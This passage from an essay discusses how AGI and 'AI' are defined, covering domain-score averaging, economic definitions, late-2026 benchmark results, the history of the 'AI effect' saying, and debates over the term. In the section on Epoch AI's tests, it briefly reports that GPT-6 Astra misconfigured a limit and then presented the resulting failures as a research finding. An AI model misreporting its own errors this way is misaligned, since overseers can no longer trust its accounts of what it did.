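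OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with much stronger models, so these totals are a record of 2025, but the method is less dated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the method with using a list of domains that psychologists fixed in advance, which stops developers from choosing only the domains where their systems do well. The same paper notes that the method measures breadth as coverage of domains, not as the ability to cope with novel conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore closer to those who count tasks than to Chollet, even though some of their tests use unfamiliar problems.

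A different list of domains would give a different total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a standard list of sixteen broad human abilities and finds six missing, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". Anyone who thinks physical tasks such as folding laundry take a lot of thought will object to this exclusion.

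They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system, such as a chatbot that relies on other programs, uses a strength to cover for a weakness. It may keep a huge amount of text in its working memory because it can't form lasting memories, or look facts up because its recall is unreliable. In their view, this creates an illusion of generality. That seems too harsh as a general rule, since people also keep diaries and look things up, but it is a fair complaint when the workaround fails. They argue that a long working memory becomes costly and overloaded on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

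### One system, two verdicts

Adding up scores across domains involves an unstated decision about how much a weakness should matter. One invented system scores 100 out of 100 for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and speed, 80 for reasoning, working memory, memory retrieval, vision and hearing, and only 10 for memory storage. A second invented system scores 75 in every domain, which is also the assumed pass mark for "general".

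*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, objects that the ordinary average lets excellence in one domain make up for the complete absence of another. The alternatives it considers all belong to one family of averages. For ten scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub>,

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

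Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. At *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. As *p* goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score matters.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 81 | 75 |
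| Geometric mean | 71 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | 49 | 75 |
| Weakest domain | 10 | 75 |

The uneven system counts as general and scores higher than the even one when measured by its average across domains, but the same system counts as very narrow when measured by its weakest domain.

The rules also give different weight to the same improvement. If engineers raise the memory score from 10 to 20, the average rises by one point, as it would if they added ten points to vision, but the harmonic mean rises from 49 to 66. The result of the weakest-domain rule also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. In the standard list of sixteen abilities, storing and retrieving long-term memories count as a single ability. If one merges the storage and retrieval domains and averages their scores, the invented system's weakest score rises from 10 to 45, even though the system hasn't changed.

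Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. In their example, a system with a total of 90 per cent scores zero for memory storage and so would have a kind of amnesia. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter, because a system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of tests passes a threshold.

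The weakest-domain rule is too strict, though. It would class a well-educated blind adult as a narrow intelligence for scoring close to zero on visual processing, which is unacceptable. But the ordinary average is too lenient, because it ignores a gap that would ruin a system's work. Something in between is probably best, though no theorem determines the value of *p*.

### Share of human work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI without reference to psychology, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because it measures which jobs a machine could do, which many people care about. It also gives more weight to work that people pay more for.

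Some economic definitions of AGI are plainly bad. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can earn billions too. Their objection doesn't apply to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to a share of work rather than a sum of money.

Paul Weitzel objects that machines already met the charter's definition in the Victorian era. Much of the paid work of the time was spinning, weaving, threshing, pumping and hauling, and machines such as the power loom came to do these jobs faster and more cheaply than people.

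One reply is that the looms weren't "highly autonomous", since somebody had to stand beside them. Another is that Weitzel's objection depends on which year's list of jobs is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that farming and cloth-making take up 80 of every 100 working hours, and that machines then take over both. Machines now outperform people at 80 per cent of the work on the old list. But people move into offices, schools and shops, and on a new list the machines' share starts again near zero. If the list is undated, machines can meet the definition and later stop meeting it because people's jobs have changed. Fixing the list at 2018, the year of the charter, removes this problem.

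The most convincing reply is that no Victorian machine did more than one of these jobs. A loom, for example, couldn't thresh wheat. If the definition requires a single system to do most of the work, no Victorian machine comes close to meeting it. But this rules out the loom because it is narrow, not because of its economic value. The share of human work that machines do can measure how far automation has gone, but it separates general systems from narrow ones only if one counts each system separately.

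### Whether the machines of 2026 qualify

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, concluding that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems "that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

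Chen and colleagues begin by assuming that people have general intelligence. People have it in different degrees, and no one is good at everything, so, they argue, it would be unfair to demand perfection or universal expertise from a machine. People also judge one another's intelligence by what they do and say, and Chen and colleagues think large language models pass by the same standard. In their view, sceptics who find a new missing ability after each success hold a dogma rather than a theory.

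Critics object to comparing a person and a language model only by their outputs. People got the concept of intelligence from the human mind, a natural phenomenon they don't fully understand. Engineers built the models and know their operating principle, which is the statistical prediction of text. On this view, similar behaviour doesn't show that it has the same cause in both.

That doubt about the word "intelligent" is reasonable, but it has little bearing on the word "general", because one can count the kinds of work a system does without knowing whether it understands any of them. A reader's comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) is more relevant to breadth. The reader finds many familiar objections to human-level AI no longer persuasive, but wonders whether a system without a body or a life of its own can learn everything that people learn, including how to understand emotions.

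The claims grew bolder as the models improved. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, believed AGI had arrived. Two months later, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. His standard was an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer.

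Mollick's trials explain the hesitation. He asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. It worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games, all at the first attempt. He then told it to launch a business, and it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a newsletter about upcoming construction projects. The plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. Finally, he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced accurate but joyless web pages. The model hadn't noticed the problem itself, but it fixed the pages within minutes when he complained.

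### Breadth and unevenness in late 2026

Larger tests suggest the same conclusion as Mollick's. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

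Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent managed 2.5 per cent of the projects at the launch in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5.

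A system that can satisfy clients on two in five projects, across such different fields, is general-purpose by any ordinary standard. But it fails a "most work" standard, even on a test that excludes phone calls, meetings and physical labour. These scores reflect the set-up as well as the model. In July, a second agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project while its rivals had $50.

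The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models met 65 per cent of the standards an employee would be held to. It calls this "still a failed task", because somebody has to find and fix each mistake. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 per cent of its runs couldn't return an answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

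The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The "none" result depends partly on how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks machines have mastered will always show them failing at the rest. The result is good evidence that the models have gaps, but it doesn't tell us much about what share of Epoch's work they can do.

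Newer results show the same unevenness. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from 206 specialist tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best score at its launch on 2 November was 12 per cent (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was in first place, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found it bad at software engineering. Lee had found a similar pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

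| Test | What it covers | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 99.9% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Standards for an employee's work | About 82% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects a client would accept | 41.3% |
| GDPx | Specialist tasks in eleven valuable fields | 12% at launch |

All four scores are for models from autumn 2026. Depending on which row they picked, someone could call current systems fully general or barely competent. The percentages mostly reflect how hard each test is and what it counts as success, so none of them measures generality by itself.

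### What measurement would decide

Narrow and general systems differ by degree, because every measure of breadth runs from low to high without an obvious break. Breadth also has several dimensions, since different measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using the definition psychologists already have. A single number describes a person's general intelligence tolerably well, but it describes a machine badly if the machine excels at mathematics and can't remember what happened the day before.

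The line between narrow and general systems can be usable even though it is a matter of degree, like the line between bald men and others. The chatbot has a wider range than the chess program, the spam filter and the protein-structure predictor, which are narrow by every measure here, though the smartphone remains a borderline case. Someone who wants to reserve "AI" for general-purpose systems needs only this modest standard of range. Most of the dispute in 2026 is about a much higher standard, whether a system matches people at nearly every task, and a chatbot can fail that and still be general-purpose.

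A decisive test for the higher standard would start with a dated list of the kinds of mental work people do, fixed before anyone saw a score. Testers would draw tasks from the list at random and keep the easy ones. They would include some tasks that no system had practised and some that take weeks, so that a system had to remember what it learned. One unchanged system would attempt them all, with its tools and budget stated, alongside skilled adults who could use their own tools. People would have to grade the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried automatic judges on the Remote Labor Index, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, partly because judging such work takes the same skills as doing it.

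A system that matched the typical skilled adult in every field on the list would count as general whether it was judged by its average score, its weakest field or any rule in between. If it matched that adult in nine fields but failed badly in the tenth, the test would show where the gap was, but people would still have to decide how much that gap should count.

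## Why the boundary of the term moves

Nobody has ever fixed the meaning of "AI" with a dated list of tasks, though such a list could fix the meaning of "general". Since 1955, people have stopped calling route planners AI and started applying the term to curve-fitting and chatbots. Some of these changes followed technical success, while others had financial motives.

### A saying with many authors

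People usually credit John McCarthy with the popular saying that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. In *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, O'Toole (2024) traced the saying and found no attribution to McCarthy before October 2011, the month he died. Three well-known books on AI, by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, all rely on a 2012 article for the attribution.

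The 2011 source is an obituary of McCarthy by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, who took McCarthy's programming course at Stanford and reported hearing him say the line. This is decent evidence, but it relies on one man's memory. A month later, Crick (2011), in *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, printed the line as McCarthy's response to the over-promises of AI in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Meyer had discussed those over-promises in the same paragraph as the line, but hadn't said McCarthy was responding to them.

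The idea itself is much older, as a selection from O'Toole's list shows.

| Date | Who | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Bertram Raphael, according to Donald Michie | AI is a collective name for problems that nobody can yet solve properly by computer |
| 1979 | Larry Tesler, according to Douglas Hofstadter | "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" |
| May 1982 | Anonymous | "If it's useful, it isn't AI" |
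| May 1983 | Beau Sheil | Once you find out what you're doing, "it isn't AI anymore" |
| 1984 | Anonymous | "If it works, it isn't AI" |
| June 1985 | Severo Ornstein | Thoroughly solved problems become "just another computer program" |
| October 2011 | McCarthy, according to Meyer | "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more" |

*The Current State Of AI*, an early 1983 opinion piece by Roger Schank, who ran AI research at Yale, considers defining AI as getting machines to do what only humans had done before. Schank objected that once a computer performs such a task, the task is no longer uniquely human "and thus no longer AI". He wrote that AI researchers had known about this problem for some time, so the idea was probably common in the field before anyone phrased it memorably.

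The versions disagree about whether a program loses the label because it is useful, because it works, or because somebody understands it. A pocket calculator meets all three conditions, but a large language model meets only the first two, since researchers can only partly explain how it arrives at a particular answer. It would therefore have stopped being AI according to the 1984 version but not Sheil's.

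Tesler's remark circulates in two forms. Hofstadter's is about AI, while Kasparov, in 2017, quoted Tesler as saying that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck made a similar point about thinking in 1979, writing that whenever somebody got a computer to play good draughts, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Rodney Brooks likewise said in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as "just computation".

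Calling a system AI is different from claiming that it is intelligent. Someone can stop calling a route planner AI without ever having thought it was intelligent, and many researchers call chess programs AI while insisting that they don't think.

### Where finished techniques go

Meyer's example of relabelling is garbage collection, the automatic recovery of computer memory that a program no longer needs. McCarthy built it for his programming language Lisp around 1960. Meyer wrote that it was once advanced AI and that by 2011 it was just an algorithm that stopped smartphones from freezing.

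Stuart Russell gives another example in a conversation that Appleton quotes on her website. A phone that gives driving directions computes the shortest path and allows for expected delays. Russell calls this a classical AI algorithm from the late 1960s and early 1970s, and says no one thinks of it as AI anymore.

Some techniques stopped being counted as AI because specialists in other fields took them over. An early goal of AI was to write programs that could factorise polynomials, differentiate and integrate. According to O'Toole, researchers made so much progress that the topic became part of another field, the design and analysis of algorithms. McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes while AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems.

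A simpler cause is that working systems get their own names. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people increasingly say "facial recognition" rather than "AI". He thinks many people who talk to their phones see speech-to-text as a tool and don't think of it as intelligent. The *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) explains that people stop seeing systems as AI because the systems "fade to the background". Neither explanation assumes that people are defensive about human abilities.

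Hawley, who trained as a computational astrophysicist, also describes an experience that casts doubt on the versions about understanding. He had written equation-solving programs for years without thinking they learned anything. Then he followed a tutorial in which a small neural network learns to add binary numbers. The network made many mistakes at first but gradually mastered the task, and he felt he had created "a tiny *agent*".

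Hawley rebuilt the network's calculations in a large spreadsheet to see how it worked. His enthusiasm fell somewhat, but he says this was mostly because the work was tedious. When he showed the code to students two years later, he felt nearly the same wonder again. Hardly anyone feels that way about a pocket calculator, though it adds faster and more reliably than this network. For Hawley at least, watching a machine improve mattered more than what it could do or whether he understood it.

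### Was Go demoted unfairly?

Many people cite these sayings to complain that critics keep changing the criteria for AI once machines meet them. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) makes this case at length, using the board game Go as an example. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Just before the match, computer scientists thought such a win was at least a decade away, and some writers held that Go required a creative intuition that machines couldn't have.

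Afterwards, Krašovec argues, critics began to rate Go less highly. In 2023 the writer James Bridle grouped Go with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles" and contrasted it with imagination and creativity. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri pointed out that Go has fixed, formal rules and a closed environment. Kate Crawford explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as statistical analysis on a huge scale.

Krašovec argues that people find it hard to imagine intelligence without self-awareness because they experience their own intelligence as self-awareness. On this account, when a machine is plainly intelligent but plainly not self-aware, they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. Meyer offers a cruder explanation in a blog post listed under *Artificial Intelligence*, suggesting that people increasingly say AI is not intelligent because they are terrified of it.

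Krašovec is right that "it's just statistics" is a poor argument, since, as he says, one could equally dismiss Lee Sedol's play as neurons firing. But his evidence that people moved the goalposts is weaker than it looks. Showing this requires the same person's opinion before and after 2016, and the people who said before then that Go needed intuition are mostly not the people who belittled it later.

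People can also change their minds about what requires intelligence for an innocent reason, which is that they have learned something about the task. Someone might have believed that only a broadly intelligent being could play Go well, and then learned from AlphaGo that this was false. The historian Thomas Haigh describes chess this way in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that researchers eventually mastered chess, but with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks. The arithmetic done by human computers lost its prestige in much the same way. Gray and Suri's remark about Go's closed environment is also a fair point about breadth, whatever their motive.

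Krašovec does something similar himself. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous and effective decisions based on sensing an environment, and concludes that early AI was unintelligent because it only applied preset rules. His definition excludes programs that many people in the 1960s thought were intelligent. He may have a good reason for excluding them, but the critics of AlphaGo may have a good reason too.

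His history is also doubtful. He claims that people seldom denied AI's intelligence when it performed poorly and do so more now because it performs well. But O'Toole found more than a dozen versions of the complaint from 1971 to 1988, when AI programs could do very little by later standards.

### What Santoro and Monin measured

In 2023, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five experimental studies of a related idea, with 5,111 participants, and named their result the "AI Effect". According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), the project began when they noticed that conversations about AlphaGo's victories drifted to what AI couldn't yet do.

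The researchers listed twenty human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of them, such as doing computations, using language, using logic and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

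In the main test, about 800 people read an article. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the others read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

One of the remaining studies tested whether the effect came from treating something non-human as a person, and another tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

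Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but participants who had read about AI did not rate logic or language as less essential to being human. The two psychologists repeat this finding in their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Accounts that say people stop seeing logic as essential to being human once machines have it are therefore wrong. Simmons's phrase that people's sense of human nature "narrowed" could also mislead, since some ratings rose and none fell.

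The SPSP summary goes slightly beyond the data when it compares the result to pocket calculators, which it says made mental algebra irrelevant to demonstrating intelligence. The comparison implies that an ability lost importance as a sign of intelligence, but the experiments found no such loss.

More importantly, the studies measured ideas about human nature, and nobody asked the participants what counts as AI or whether any machine was intelligent. The results therefore don't directly support the saying that working systems lose the label, and they count slightly against Kasparov's version of Tesler's remark. If people thought of intelligence as whatever machines can't do, one might expect a reminder that machines use logic to make logic seem less important. But the results don't refute his version, because an attribute can be essential to being human without being a mark of intelligence.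 The participants also read their articles in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and people who now use chatbots every day may react differently.

### When the word was a liability

People have dropped the AI label because of success, but in the late 1980s they also dropped it because it had become bad for business. The archived web page *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, computers built specially for AI programs, to 1987. The American government's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Sales of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were lowest around 1993.

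According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, people in the 1980s called any program an expert system if it automated a complex process by applying rules. In the 1990s, vendors sold the same basic idea as "business logic". Some corporate AI groups carried on under other names. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999.

University researchers were also careful about using the term. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, from the investment firm Pebblebed, someone who studied computer science in the mid-1990s recalls that researchers went to great lengths to avoid the name for much work that was "in hindsight undeniably AI". The most striking example given is the 1997 paper that introduced long short-term memory, a type of neural network later very widely used. According to Pebblebed, the paper uses the word "neural"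 only for competing systems and calls its own invention a "novel, efficient, gradient-based method".

When neural networks revived, their supporters mostly promoted them as machine learning, deep learning or big data. Haigh says this was partly because the AI winter had stigmatised the term "AI", and partly because researchers who preferred hand-written symbols and rules dominated the main AI association, so neural network specialists felt more at home elsewhere. As late as 2011, Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee and found few were interested.

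A shortage of money explains only part of this. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition researchers had largely been a separate community since the 1950s. Many of them worked in engineering schools and had never been part of AI. AI researchers had also pushed neural networks out of the field, although the Dartmouth proposal had listed artificial neurons among its topics. By the 1980s, AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks.

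Whether speech recognition counted as AI depended heavily on the institution. The Pentagon's research agency classed its speech programme of the 1970s as AI. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group worked on the same problem by calculating which words were likely to follow others, and the company didn't consider this AI. Saying that researchers or vendors "avoided" the label assumes that it applied to their work in the first place, which is clearer for the expert-system vendors than for Jelinek's group.

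### When the word sells

People apply the label "AI" to more things when the field is doing well. At the convention of AI researchers in Austin in 1984, near the height of the expert-systems boom, a brochure for a product named The Intelligent Machine Model carried the slogan "We've built a better brain."

Hawley describes how the same thing happened in the 2010s. He suggests that researchers chose among three names for similar work, with "statistics" arousing the least public enthusiasm, "machine learning" more and "artificial intelligence" the most. The mathematics made this easy. Many introductory courses in machine learning begin with fitting a straight line *y* = *ax* + *b* to a set of points. The program looks for the values of *a* and *b* that make the total squared error,

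Σ (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ax*<sub>i</sub> − *b*)²,

as small as possible. Training a neural network is a similar search with far more adjustable numbers. So if line-fitting is machine learning, and machine learning is a branch of AI, then line-fitting is AI. Scientists had been fitting curves for centuries, and many of them had never thought of it in that way.

Each step of this argument is defensible, but the conclusion would let almost any company that forecasts its sales say that it uses AI. Hawley infers that whether a system is called AI now depends more on its intended use than on its algorithm. He also notes that the term was narrowing at the same time, because people had begun to dismiss older programs by saying "That's not really AI, that's just...". An expert system such as the tax program TurboTax could lose the label in the same years that curve-fitting gained it.

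The return of the old name puzzled Haigh. The computer industry normally invents new names to make its products exciting, and he lists electronic data processing, then management information systems, then knowledge management. In the 2020s vendors instead gave new technology a name from the 1950s. He thinks popular culture explains this, because "large language model" sounds technical and unfamiliar, while nearly everyone has met artificial intelligence in films and novels.

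Artzi adds that most machine-learning researchers didn't choose the change. He says the term took over their field from outside, through funding initiatives and public communication, and then influenced what they worked on. Pebblebed remarked that by 2025 almost everything involving a computing device was "struggling to be seen as 'AI'".

Haigh reproduces a chart from Google's Ngram tool, which measures how often phrases appear in scanned books. The chart shows "machine learning" rising steeply during the 2010s and overtaking both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science", which is consistent with researchers preferring the narrower name then. Galanos (2023), in *To have done with AI and Internet summer*, finds a related change around ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, as talk of "Web 2.0" gave way to talk of machine learning.

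But the Ngram chart can't show what people meant by "AI". To measure that, someone would have to sample sentences containing the term from each year and record what it refers to in each, such as a robot, a research field, a spam filter or a chatbot.

In slides for a talk, Haigh calls AI a brand, and says he doesn't mean this as an insult. He observes that companies manage commercial brands tightly, whereas "artificial intelligence" is unusually vague about the methods it refers to and has changed abruptly over time. Nobody owns the term the way a company owns a trademark, so researchers can't stop a vendor from calling a spreadsheet formula AI.

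### How chatbots became the standard example

Gil and Selman (2019), two leaders of the main American AI association, were already complaining in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* that people used the term loosely. They wrote that people sometimes equated AI with machine learning, and sometimes used it to mean robots, conversation machines, or the simple programs that control characters in computer games, among other things.

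A little over two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Haigh wrote that anyone at his university who mentioned artificial intelligence was "almost certainly" talking about generative AI. Protein folding and drug discovery were getting less attention, at least for a time. Both Haigh's remark and Brooks's similar one are impressions, not survey results.

Haigh enjoys the irony, because Wooldridge had written in a 2021 history of AI that internet chatbots were "not AI". Wooldridge was referring to programs that match keywords to canned replies, like ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. A chatbot built on a large language model works differently, so Wooldridge didn't have to change his definition of AI to include it. In this case, the word "chatbot" had come to refer to a new kind of program.

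The change since 2022 has therefore both widened and narrowed the term. It now covers a type of product that AI researchers used to complain about. In casual speech, it tends to leave out protein-structure predictors and spam filters, although people would probably still count both as AI.

### Definitions that move on purpose

Some writers have made the moving boundary part of the definition. In a 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich defined AI as research into getting computers to do things "at which, at the moment, people are better", as *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* quotes her. (Haigh's column reverses the meaning by printing "machines" for "people".) Rich said this avoided the philosophical disputes over the words "artificial" and "intelligence". By then the early predictions had become an embarrassment, and according to Haigh, textbooks had stopped mentioning the dream of human-like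 machines.

Her definition is easy to state exactly. Let *m*(*x*, *t*) be how well the best machine does task *x* at time *t*, and *h*(*x*, *t*) how well people do it. The subject matter of AI at time *t* is then the set of tasks for which

*m*(*x*, *t*) < *h*(*x*, *t*).

If artificial intelligence is defined as the set of tasks that people still do better than machines, the set shrinks each time machines overtake people at one of them. Arithmetic was already excluded before anyone coined the term, and chess dropped out around 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Folding an inside-out T-shirt still qualified at the end of 2025. If machines ever overtake people at everything, no tasks will meet this definition.

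Russell objects that the popular saying would mean AI could never be achieved. He calls the saying a little unfair because it would make AI "a field of continual failure", but he concedes that it is in some ways accurate.

Rich can answer that she was defining a field of study. When cartographers of unknown coasts finish mapping one, it comes off their list, but the map is still their achievement. In the same way, chess could stop being a topic for AI research while Deep Blue remained a product of that research.

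The objection succeeds if one uses her wording to decide which *machines* are AI. Deep Blue would then have stopped being AI around when it won, and no system could be both AI and better than people at its task. The protein-structure predictor might never have counted as AI, since people hardly did its task by thought.

Berente, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, use a different moving boundary. They describe AI as an "ever-evolving frontier of computational advancements" that takes human intelligence as its reference in tackling ever harder decision problems. Whether a system counts as AI then depends mainly on how it compares with earlier computing, so some systems will still count even when machines overtake people, as long as computing keeps advancing.

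Berente and colleagues wrote for management researchers, and the definition suits that audience. They single out autonomy, learning and inscrutability as the features that managers have to make decisions about. Managers need to pay special attention to a new system that acts by itself and makes choices they can't explain, but not to a spam filter that has worked without trouble for fifteen years.

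The definition is inconvenient for other purposes. Suppose a firm has run the same version of its speech-transcription software since 2011. The statement "this firm uses AI" could have been true then and be false now. Somebody also has to decide where the frontier is, and vendors have an interest in the answer.

In 1983 Schank asked for a definition under which software would count as AI whatever happened later, and he proposed learning as the test. A program that improves through its own experience still does so after everyone has got used to it. He admitted that defining AI this way would "disqualify most of its practitioners". It also excludes chess programs that don't learn, as do later definitions that require learning.

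The AI100 panel text that Gil and Selman adopted includes a rule of thumb that would also stop the label from being withdrawn. It would count any activity that computers can perform and people once performed as an instance of intelligence. Rich's list of tasks shrinks as machines improve, but under this rule the list of intelligent activities can only grow. Route planning, chess and the sums done by a pocket calculator would stay on the panel's list permanently.

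## The case for dropping the term and the case for keeping it vague

Because "AI" has meant so many things, listeners have to guess which meaning a speaker intends. Some critics think people should stop using the term. Others agree that it is vague but think the trouble of replacing it would outweigh the benefits.

### One name for unrelated machines

The linguist Emily Bender makes the fullest case against the term in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for an Oxford encyclopedia. She declines to define the term because she thinks it doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces, generate text or images, and supposedly recognise criminals by their faces.

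In her view, this grouping helps companies sell things. It gives the impression that a single technology predicts how proteins fold, plays chess and answers questions, which would require it to learn very flexibly. Chatbots add to this impression because people understand a sentence by imagining what its author meant, and they do this automatically even when a program produced it. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, his simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. A company that sells face-matching software can profit from the same reaction by calling its product AI, even though nobody can hold a conversation with it.

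Bender also objects to the word "intelligence". She calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept, based on race science and on the idea that a single number can represent someone's mental abilities. That history is a good reason to distrust rankings of people, but we can call a program intelligent without reducing its abilities to a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, recommended publishing a profile of ten scores. The charge that the concept is ill defined is more serious. Bender asks whether a system is AI if it can do *something* that only people could do before, or only if it can do *anything* people can do. The word "intelligence" doesn't settle this, and the two definitions include very different machines.

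Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, has complained about the term. According to *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* (Pretz, 2021), he thinks imitating human thought is neither the only goal of machine learning nor the best one. He would rather use machine learning to help people, as search engines do by organising the web. The Institute (2021), the magazine that ran the interview, quotes him as saying that people talk as if "some kind of intelligent thought in computers" were behind recent progress. Jordan and his students developed a method that finds the topics in a collection of documents without being given a list. That is cognitive labour, so the program would count as AI under the cognitive-labour criterion, but Jordan worries that the name makes people look for a mind in it.

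He also wrote in 2019 that computers would not match human abstract reasoning about the real world "for the foreseeable future". That prediction has held up poorly, since the models of 2026 solve unfamiliar puzzles and complete a fair share of professional freelance projects. His objection to calling *everything* AI has held up better, because a program that sorts documents by topic still doesn't think, just as it didn't in 2021.

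Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how AI came to seem like a single thing whose existence nobody disputes, even as they argue about it. She thinks the arguments help sustain that impression, so critics who attack "AI" without questioning whether there is such a thing may strengthen the idea. She wants them to examine particular techniques, where people use them and with what effects. Bender runs this risk because seven headings in her article begin with "AI is", including "AI is a parlor trick" and "AI is an ideology". She explains that she is describing how people have used the idea, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that all seven describe a single thing.

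### Are the systems really separate?

Bender's argument depends on her factual claim that the systems people call AI are separate and "all purpose-built", even if some have similar components.

This is true of much of her list, including protein-structure predictors and chess programs. Bender also explains that such products can be related without being one system, because engineers can train the same type of algorithm on different data. The algorithm is general-purpose, but each trained system still does one job.

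The claim is harder to defend for a chatbot, because a single trained model translates, summarises, writes code and answers questions. Bender's source for language models is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. "Few-shot" means that the model attempts a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without further training. One program can now do both translation and text generation, which are separate items on her list. The best models in late 2026 also do such a wide range of tasks that they are hard to describe as "purpose-built".

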